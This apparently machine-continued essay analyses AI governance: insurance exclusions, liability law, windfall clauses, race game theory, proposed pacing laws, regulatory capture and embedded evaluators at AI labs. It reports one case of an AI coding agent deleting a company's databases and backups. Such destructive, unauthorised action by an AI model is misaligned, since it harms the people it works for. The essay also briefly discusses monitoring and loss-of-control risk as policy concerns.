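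Many insurers are moving away from covering AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that large carriers were asking regulators to let them exclude these risks from their policies. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording most American insurers use, published optional exclusions for generative AI. The insurer Berkley went further, with an "absolute" exclusion for any claim arising from the use or development of AI, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called such exclusions a backward step and said it would recommend that clients look elsewhere.

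The law firm Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (April 2026) advised businesses that many AI losses still fell under their ordinary policies. Cyber insurers have begun to cover AI explicitly, though a $5 million policy may pay only $500,000 on an AI claim, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). The article describes the case of PocketOS, a software company whose AI coding agent deleted its databases and backups in nine seconds in April 2026. The agent had valid credentials and there was no intruder, so a policy that covers break-ins might not pay.

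Insurers worry most about one faulty model harming thousands of customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon thinks the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not 10,000 connected claims. Insurance works by pooling accidents that happen independently, but most businesses that use AI depend on models from a few developers.

The new specialist insurers include the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, co-founded by the former Anthropic employee Rune Kvist. Their policies may do more for safety than their size suggests, because insurers often test a system in simulations before covering it, which amounts to an outside audit. But a company that wants a $50 million policy needs to show only that it is unlikely to cause a $50 million loss.

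### What the law says now

In the United States, most claims against AI developers rest on negligence or product liability, which makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products. Software makers have largely avoided both, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* suggests AI may end this and warns that lawsuits could halt innovation. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide and treated its app as a product. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects websites from liability for what their users post, but it may not protect AI companies, because their models help write the content.

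Legislators disagree about whether to extend or limit liability. California's governor vetoed a bill in September 2024 that would have let the state's attorney general sue developers over catastrophic harm. In 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a federal law that would treat AI systems as products, while Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed to shield developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed enough about their models. Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed Part II* makes a historical case for limits, arguing that America has sharply restricted lawsuits against providers of other basic technologies over misuse of those technologies.

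The European Union has gone further on products. Its revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, and a court may presume that a product was defective if the technology makes this too difficult to prove. But only individuals can claim, so a company couldn't claim if an AI agent attacked its servers. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove a link between a developer's fault and the harm.

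In November 2026 Amodei supported keeping existing liability alongside new AI rules but argued that it is not enough on its own, according to thezvi, who agrees with both points. Weil also wants new rules to leave room for lawsuits, but he would make liability the main tool. They differ more over the standard of liability. Amodei would hold companies responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, so a victim would still have to prove negligence.

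*Страх от загуба на контрол* mentions that some opponents of AI have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to stop AI development. A court order to do so would come before the harm, whereas damages are awarded after it.

### Which harms reach the developer

Liability has the most effect on accidents that harm an identifiable victim and cost less than the developer can pay. For example, if an AI agent breaks into another company's servers, the developer faces little market penalty, but a court can make it pay the victim. A disaster that Anthropic could pay for might bankrupt a start-up with an equally dangerous model before the victims were fully compensated. One remedy, proposed in Lawfare, is "shared residual liability", which would make the leading AI firms jointly responsible for damage that one of them couldn't cover. They would then have a financial reason to monitor one another,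 as nuclear operators do.

Courts can't easily hold a developer liable for making its rivals hurry. Weil gives the example of Meta publishing a model that helps Chinese laboratories catch up. OpenAI then rushes and releases a system that does harm. He thinks no court would hold Meta liable. Critics accuse Anthropic of causing this kind of harm by racing to the front, and tort law doesn't cover it. Weil also accepts that liability doesn't work if a government takes over AI development, or if courts in one country can't enforce judgments in another.

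Liability is also paid in money, which limits its effect on the people in charge. A $10 billion award would cost Anthropic's founders about $1 billion through their shares. That should matter a great deal to someone who builds AI to get rich, but much less to a billionaire who hopes AI will give him another century of life or who expects to be out of reach of the courts if he wins.

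## Sharing the gains so that losing the race matters less

A developer that expects to be beyond the reach of the courts if it wins the race has little reason to fear damages. It might still race less hard if coming second were nearly as good as winning.

Suppose two companies are competing for a prize of $100 billion, and skipping a safety test would raise either one's chance of winning by ten percentage points. If the winner takes everything, skipping the test is worth $10 billion. If the winner keeps $70 billion and the loser gets $30 billion, winning is worth $40 billion more than losing, so skipping the test is worth $4 billion. A company that puts the cost of the extra danger to itself at $6 billion would skip the test in the first case and run it in the second.

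### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out the best-known plan, in which a company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became extremely large. The profit bands are set as shares of world output, and each rate applies only to the profit within its band, as with income tax. The table converts the paper's illustrative rates into dollars at today's world output of roughly $120 trillion a year.

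| Yearly profit as a share of world output | In dollars today | Share of that band given away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company with a profit of $2.4 trillion, or 2% of world output, would give away about $250 billion, a tenth of that profit. No company had ever earned enough to reach the 20% band. Anthropic would owe nothing today, even if its annualized revenue of $68 billion, based on its latest quarter, were all profit.

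The money would go to a separate body that spends it for the public good. O'Keefe and colleagues leave its design open, but want it to spend effectively, answer to outsiders and give people everywhere some voice. It could also help people in countries with no AI companies to tax. The proposal is mainly meant to address unemployment and inequality, so any effect on the race is a side benefit.

### Why a company might sign early

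Signing has a low expected cost while a windfall looks unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year, but they estimate that signing would have an expected cost of $649 million in 2019, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. (They reduce each payment by a tenth for every year of delay. The usual formula for a 10% discount rate gives about $1.1 billion.) In return, the company might find it easier to recruit idealistic researchers, and governments might be less inclined to seize its profits.

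The low expected cost also matters legally, because American directors have to act in the company's interest. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost at signing. They compare the promise to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay at the time and later brought him more than $5 billion.

The same factors discourage signing late. If the same payments had a 20% chance of starting in five years, the expected cost would be about $670 billion, and directors would struggle to defend signing as good for shareholders. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a company becomes less willing to sign as its chance of a windfall grows. The companies least likely to pay therefore have the strongest self-interested reason to sign. No leading developer has announced signing such a clause.

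### When racing firms would agree to give the prize away

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which only the winner's safety matters. The winner gives a fraction τ of the prize (worth 1) to good causes, which narrows the gap between winning and losing from the enmity, e, to (1 − τ)e.

A new parameter, donation enmity, measures how much firms mind giving the prize away. At 0, a donated prize is worth as much to them as one they keep, and at 1 it is worth nothing to them. The promise to donate takes effect only if every firm signs, so no firm puts itself at a disadvantage by signing first.

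The main example has two firms, with µ = 2 and e = 0.5. Without the promise, the chance of disaster is 23% and each firm expects a payoff of about 0.58. If the winner has to give everything away, neither firm gains by cutting safety, so the risk falls to zero and each firm's payoff is the value it places on the donation. Both should therefore sign if they value a donated prize at 0.58 or more, which means a donation enmity of up to about 0.4.

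Smaller promises reduce the risk much less. At a donation enmity of 0.4, giving away half the prize lowers the risk from 23% to 15%, but giving away a tenth lowers it only to 22%. A tenth is what a company earning 2% of world output would give away under O'Keefe's rates.

Firms are more willing to sign the promise when the race is more dangerous, because they have more to gain from making it safe. With five firms instead of two, the risk without a promise is 45% and each firm's expected payoff is only 0.33. They would sign even if they slightly preferred a rival's victory to the money going to the chosen causes.

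Firms can also sign after they learn who is ahead. In the earlier example, where e is 1, the leader is 0.3 ahead and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If it values donated money half as much as money it keeps, promising to give away about 82% makes complete safety its best choice and raises its expected payoff from 0.3 to 0.59. But a leader so far ahead that it can already choose complete safety without losing the race gains nothing from the promise and won't sign.

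Bova and colleagues call an early promise credible because firms that learn their position during the race usually still prefer it to having no promise. I think this leaves open whether the winner would pay, which the model assumes. The leader in the example pledged 82% of the prize to escape a 70% risk, but that risk is gone once its system has worked safely. It can then keep 59% of the prize by paying or all of it by not paying.

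### Tan's critical share

In Tan's model, the share S goes to the losing rival, which has a stronger effect than giving to charity. Tan calculates the share at which a developer would wait until deployment is worthwhile for both players together:

S* = pD/(I + 2pD).

With I = 1, p = 10% and D = 100, this is 10/21, or about 48%. The table shows what happens with smaller shares.

| Share that goes to the loser | Leading beats following when V is above | Deploying beats nobody deploying when V is above |
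|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 12.2 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 15.3 |
| 40% | 5.6 | 20.4 |
| 45% | 11.1 | 22.2 |
| 48% | 23.3 | 23.3 |

The suicide region lies between the last two columns. Sharing a fifth of the prize barely changes the incentive to deploy first, and most of the improvement comes just before an equal split. The critical share is a third when the expected loss, pD, equals the cost of building, I, and it approaches a half as the expected loss grows.

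Tan suggests a windfall clause to share the prize, but O'Keefe's version pays the public rather than the losing developer. Giving the rival a dollar narrows the gap between winning and losing by two dollars, since the winner has one less and the loser one more, while giving it to a cause that neither cares about narrows the gap by only one. The winner would therefore have to give away about 95% of the prize to get the same effect as giving the rival half that share. Under O'Keefe's illustrative rates, even a company whose profits equalled the whole world's output would give away only 47% of them.

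A nearly equal split of the gains leaves companies with almost no reason to win the race. Investors in the winner would get little more than investors in the loser, and they would probably object long before the race ended. If investors knew about the split in advance, they might not fund either company. That would also slow the race, but it makes a voluntary agreement hard to imagine.

### Power and the problem of collecting

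Part of the prize in Tan's model is lasting military and political dominance, which is much harder to share than money. If a third of the prize is power that the winner keeps, sharing 48% of the prize takes 71% of the money. If power makes up more than about 52%, even handing over all the money isn't enough.

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that their clause shares profits but leaves control of the technology in private hands. The same is true of personal giving. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, which should weaken any financial reason to race. But a founder who wants to decide how AI develops still has to win the race.

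Control also affects whether anyone can collect the money. Ordinary evasion looks manageable, because the contract could count the profits of every subsidiary, and a company that sold its AI to a firm that hadn't signed would owe a share of the sale price. But a winner richer than most governments could bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers, or outmatch the other side's lawyers with its own AI. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the recipients part ownership and access to the same AI, but they don't claim that this would be enough. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues had already conceded in *The Windfall Clause* (2019), a shorter version of the proposal, that the clause alone probably can't stop a firm that deliberately ignores it.

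### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI once made two promises of this kind. One, in its 2018 charter, concerned control. OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to assist it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

OpenAI gave up little by making the promise in 2018, when it was a small non-profit laboratory. The promise also let OpenAI judge whether a rival was safety-conscious and close enough to success, and it left the terms to case-by-case agreements. A developer that steps aside without a guaranteed share gives up all the gains from winning, so a purely self-interested one would always conclude that the conditions hadn't been met.

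OpenAI has never announced that it invoked the promise. It came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, when the board that had just fired Altman approached Anthropic about a merger, but the merger did not happen. In April 2026, Euronews (2026) reported that under its new principles OpenAI would no longer step aside. That month Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued for sharing the technology widely so that nobody holds the ring. The charter proposed nearly the opposite, combining two leading developers' efforts in one project.

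OpenAI's second promise, made in 2019, was to cap its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and give anything above that to the non-profit. The 2025 restructuring replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26%, according to The Fletcher School, and Microsoft owns 27%, for which it invested $13.8 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The Foundation will also receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

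As a simplified example, suppose investors had put in $10 billion, all of it under a 100-fold cap, which would limit their returns to $1 trillion. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the non-profit would get nothing under the old cap and $260 billion from its new 26% stake. If the company were worth $10 trillion, the non-profit would get $9 trillion under the cap but $2.6 trillion from the stake, plus whatever the extra shares brought. The new arrangement gives the public more from an ordinary success and much less from the kind of windfall the cap was designed for.

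According to the Fletcher School, the main goal of the restructuring was to attract more private investment. A developer in a race needs capital, and investors prefer a company that doesn't limit their returns. O'Keefe and colleagues had worried that companies without a windfall clause would draw investors away from those with one. They proposed paying the public in shares, so that a company could still issue new shares that had first claim on its profits.

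### Mergers and a single project

Two rivals can also share the prize by merging. In Tan's example with a prize worth 5, both developers can expect a loss whether they lead or follow, but if they merge, they can wait and get 0. Evenly matched rivals therefore have a reason to merge, but a developer confident of winning has little reason to do so. A merger also leaves the race unchanged if a third developer is close behind.

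Some proposals would merge competing efforts into one project. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. In 2025 Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggested that an AGI project could copy Intelsat, the international organisation set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States began with a majority stake in Intelsat, and other members received a vote and a share of the revenue. This arrangement might suit a leading country that needs other countries' chips, money or consent, because it could stay in charge. Countries that are far behind would gain most, since they have almost no chance of winning the race alone.

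A member that learned enough from the project could still leave and build its own system. Something similar happened at OpenAI, where Amodei and several colleagues resigned in 2020 and then founded Anthropic. The project would have to keep its models and computing power under joint control, so that anyone who left would start well behind. Joint control on paper would not be enough, because a country that physically held everything could expel its partners.

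### Competition law

Companies that want to share their gains also have to consider competition law, which generally forbids agreements between rivals that reduce competition. A joint promise to give to charity is fairly safe. O'Keefe and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission has accepted that competitors can cooperate on social responsibility without harming competition.

Splitting profits with a rival is much legally riskier. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against two newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, that had pooled their profits and set prices together. Courts are suspicious of such agreements because a company that receives half of its rival's profits has less reason to offer lower prices or a better product. Tan's remedy relies on the same effect to make developers care less about beating each other, so it would probably lead to somewhat higher prices or worse products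 for customers.

Agreements to slow down have a bad precedent too. Also in 1969, the American government sued the big carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the carmakers settled. AI developers would argue that their delay protects the public, but a court would decide whether to believe them. Regulators can also block mergers that would substantially reduce competition, and a merger between two of the few leading developers would be an obvious target.

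Governments can remove these obstacles. In 1970 Congress passed a law that let struggling newspapers combine their business operations and share profits, as long as their newsrooms stayed separate. AI developers that wanted to share the gains would probably need a similar exemption, and lawmakers could attach conditions to it, such as outside safety testing.

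## Laws and agreed limits on pace

A legislature could exempt AI developers from competition law so that they can slow down together, or it could order them to slow down. Some developers have asked for something like such an order. Sceptics think a market leader that wants regulation is looking for protection from competitors, but a selfish developer could also want a binding rule because it fears its rivals' carelessness and would fall too far behind if it alone were careful.

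### Why a developer might want to be bound

In the earlier game with V = 10, D = 90 and p = 5%, both developers build and each has an expected payoff of −4.5, although each would get 0 if both paused. The table shows a developer's expected payoff from building if a law fines anyone who builds, with fines in the same units as the prize.

| Fine | Building while the rival pauses (pausing gives 0) | Building while the rival builds (pausing gives −14) | Best choice |
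|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | −4.5 | Build, whatever the rival does |
| 7 | −2 | −11.5 | Copy the rival |
| 10 | −5 | −14.5 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

With a fine of 10, both developers pause, neither pays the fine, and each is 4.5 better off than in the race. Two selfish developers would therefore vote for the law. A fine of 7 only turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so the developers would still have to trust each other to pause.

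To make trust unnecessary, the fine has to exceed (1 − p)V, where V is the value of the prize and p is the risk. When the risk is small, that is nearly the whole prize. If the authorities catch only half of those who break the law, the fine has to be twice as large.

A developer that is well ahead has less reason to agree to a pause. If it has a chance w of finishing first when both build, its expected payoff from racing is (1 − p)(2w − 1)V − pD. In this example, that payoff is positive when w is above about 74%, so a leader more confident than that would rather race than pause. It may still favor a rule that slows everyone equally, since it would keep its lead.

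Developers may also prefer a written law to unpredictable decisions by officials. The Trump administration was holding back models in the summer of 2026, with few rules and little transparency, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

### The requests of June, July and September 2026

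Until 2026 Anthropic mostly asked for transparency laws, which make developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei says stricter rules would have been premature because nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. He argues that models such as Mythos have now made the dangers clear enough to justify binding regulation.

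Amodei compares AI models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration has to approve before they can carry passengers. Under his proposal, an outside body would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results were bad enough, the government could block the model's release. Amodei adds that AI may come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments would then need harsher measures.

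The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) followed in July, signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make deliberate pacing possible, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down.

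Signatories give up very little by requesting tools, so the number of names is better evidence of the mood in the industry than of what these people would sacrifice. The statement may still have helped establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary, which is the reason John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines gave for signing it. In the race models, a developer will pause only if it thinks its rival probably will too, and more than a thousand signatures from rival companies are some evidence of that.

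In his September essay, Amodei went further and called for slower progress. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. By 2026, he argues, researchers could learn a great deal from existing systems, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps.

1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's.
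2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators alone. The second step needs help from governments, partly because of competition law.

### The five principles of 30 November

In his November essay, Amodei outlined a federal law based on these ideas. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the law would apply only to frontier companies, and that Amodei describes Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

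| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does already |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and public reports of serious incidents | Has begun to assess internal training and use |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by a government agency or licensed outsiders, with power to block a release, a training run or internal use | Lets outside organisations test and review its models |
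| Embedded evaluators | Access much like an employee's, to check that safety practices work as described | Gave six outside evaluators access in October |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve future frontier models | Will try a wait of 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment beyond set levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security | Delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks |

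The speed limit is the newest idea. Amodei wants to ban only full recursive self-improvement, with no people involved. Companies have used AI for years for tasks such as filtering training data, and he would still allow that. The waiting period would give people time to study each model before it helps to make the next one. An agency could lengthen the waiting period, and safety work would be exempt.

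A company can keep making progress while it waits, because its researchers can still use the previous model. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much time the measures would gain, using a model from the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group where Lifland works. In that model, a wait of 60 to 90 days for every improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

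Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept it up. The six-week postponement of pre-training would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, although Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. All these estimates are medians of very wide ranges, but the six-week postponement, which made the headlines, seems to gain the least time.

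For the fifth principle, Amodei considered limiting the computing power that companies can use to make models more capable. He preferred capability thresholds set by a qualified agency, and gave no figures. Lifland would rather limit computing power. An inspector can measure it without deciding whether a safety measure is good enough, and Lifland thinks the science of assessing AI risk is too weak to settle disputes about that. But a computing limit treats careful and careless companies alike, so it gives no company a reason to improve its safeguards.

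### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman proposed a different kind of limit a few hours later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that a system far beyond human understanding could escape human control even if its aims were exactly right. They want a limit on how much smarter than people AI can become, and the limit would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. At the first, it would have to show that people could still monitor what the model was doing.

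The main measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word of a text. If the model gave the N words that actually came next the probabilities q₁ to q_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × (ln q₁ + … + ln q_N)).

A model that gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their closest approximation of a model's IQ, and OpenAI has published its own figures even though they are commercially sensitive.

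According to Diario TI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures either, because they come from its internal code. These would be minor faults in a research tool but serious ones in a legal limit. A developer close to the limit would have a reason to improve the abilities that perplexity doesn't capture, so its system could become more dangerous while its score stayed the same.

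Amodei welcomed OpenAI's figures as a step towards a common measure. The two plans differ most over enforcement, since OpenAI's relies on agreement between companies. In the game above, an agreement without penalties does not change any developer's payoffs. Such an agreement helps only if the game is already a stag hunt and each developer believes that the others will comply.

### What the law already requires

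The European Union's AI Act is the most demanding AI law in force. Since August 2025 it has set duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which is very similar, takes effect in January 2027. The main duties in both laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The table compares these laws with the EU's rules and with the accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The last column shows how long a company with Anthropic's annualised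 revenue of $68 billion would take to bring in revenue equal to the largest fine.

| | Who is covered | Main duties | Largest fine | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ calculations | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |
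| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 15 days, send the state summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 8 minutes, then 23 |
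| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | None | |

Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315, which requires outside audits as well as published safety plans. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, groups the three state laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of them limits what a developer can build. The laws' sponsors called the summer's break-ins "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published by the New York State Assembly.

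The state fines are far too small to change a developer's decision about whether to race. Anthropic earned about $5.7 billion a month in its latest quarter. If releasing a model one month early raised that month's revenue by only 5%, it would bring in about $280 million more, or 280 times California's largest fine for one violation. The EU's maximum fine on the $35 billion that Anthropic earned in the year to September would be about $1 billion. The expected fine would exceed the gain if the company thought it had more than a 27% chance of paying in full. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, which earned more than $400 billion in 2025, the maximum is above $12 billion.

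The game requires a fine of nearly the whole prize, and none of these fines comes close. A developer that expected to win lasting control of the most powerful technology in the world might accept a fine of 3% of a year's revenue as a cost of competing.

Besides fining a developer, the European Commission can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which takes away the gain from releasing it. California protects employees who report dangers, so a company that hides one risks being reported by its own staff. A court can also compare a published framework with the company's conduct, which may help a victim prove negligence. These measures work best against the kinds of accident that courts can already deal with.

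### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. In 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering, according to UA.News. On this view, a company that describes its own product as a possible catastrophe is trying to get rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

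Fixed compliance costs take a larger share of a smaller developer's revenue. If tests, audits and reports cost every developer $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, but 10% of the revenue of a company that earned $500 million.

The laws' thresholds weaken the objection because they exempt most start-ups. The main duties would fall on companies such as Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, which can all afford auditors. A challenger would face the rules only once it had become large, though that might be the worst time, just as it was catching up.

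The proposed speed limit also fits the charge of self-interest badly. If an agency applied it only to models that were much better than anything else available, the leading company would have to wait while its competitors kept working, and could lose its whole lead. The limit would protect the leader better if the agency compared each new model with the same company's last one, because every company would then have to wait. Amodei's outline leaves such details to the agency.

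Economists call mixed motives like these "bootleggers and Baptists", after Bruce Yandle's 1983 account of how both groups had supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists did so for moral reasons, and the bootleggers because the bans removed their legal competition. A law with both kinds of supporter can still be good. The argument about self-interest depends on whether the developers would keep supporting the law when it began to cost them money.

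Developers don't support every limit. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, rejects even a pause, for the same reasons he gives for building AI at all. A company that wanted to win the race would take the same position, because it could still win at a slower pace but not under a ban.

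### Lobbying and state laws

The companies' political conduct is better evidence of their motives than their essays are. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying, and Meta spent about $26 million, much of it on matters other than AI. Campaign spending has been more revealing. Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes separate state laws on AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side.

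Someone can consistently want national standards and dislike having a different law in every state. But Brockman donated his own money to fight a law that requires little more than a published safety plan, and a year later he and Altman wrote that shared safety standards were essential.

The dispute over state laws is mostly about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Amodei had campaigned against the ban, which included no federal rules to replace the state laws. Supporters then tried again with federal rules attached. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft in June 2026, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the next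 bill, the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would have barred states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version that would leave stronger state laws in force.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for large technology companies, wants a single set of national AI rules. It estimates that overriding state laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would raise tax revenue, but the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The White House has also intervened in Utah. It told the state's Senate in February that a Republican's frontier AI bill was "unfixable", and the bill died there after clearing a House committee with no votes against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House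 Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Anthropic's record on preemption is mixed. It supported the laws in California, New York and Illinois. But *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the legislation it released with Amodei's June essay, called for "surgical" preemption. States could regulate matters such as child safety, but federal law would replace their rules on the safety functions it covered, which could have included parts of the laws Anthropic had just helped to pass. After a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October, one of the company's leading lobbyists promised to revise the bill, including the part on state laws. By 30 November Amodei was arguing that any federal law should be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas.

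Anthropic seems to have moved towards the stricter position under criticism. It may still have been sincere in June, since one good national law might be safer than three weak state ones. But the change suggests that public scrutiny had some effect on what Anthropic asked for, as one would expect from Alex Tabarrok's reply to the charge of capture.

### What the embedded evaluators received

The promise to embed outside evaluators is easier to test, because the evaluators can report what they were allowed to see. Amodei modelled the idea on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its staff. Evaluators could confirm that a company had stopped a training run, which would give its rivals a reason to believe the company.

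On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR this kind of access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can object publicly to the redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed.

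Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic has three levels, and at the lowest an evaluator studies a narrow question and needs permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, started at that level. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it wants evaluators to examine the evidence and share their conclusions. It also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the companies they examine. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, although the companies give it free use of their models.

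Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what the evaluators could publish. Anthropic's final terms gave the evaluators more freedom than that, though thezvi still thinks they fall short of the original promise. The companies also choose their own evaluators, which a bank can't do.

Two reports that METR published on 5 November show both how useful access can be and how a company can limit it. They came from a separate project, in which METR spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The evaluators could still state their main conclusions, but readers can't check how the evaluators reached them.

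The companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examined what Anthropic had told the public in August. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. It also concluded that the public report "overall understates" how much progress was speeding up, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports, and nobody outside the company could have discovered this from the published version.

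Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details would give other developers a guide to going faster. This is a fair point, though also one that a company with valuable secrets would want to make. An evaluator who knows the details can judge whether the argument justifies the redactions, but rivals and the public have to take the evaluator's word.

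### How developers could get around the rules

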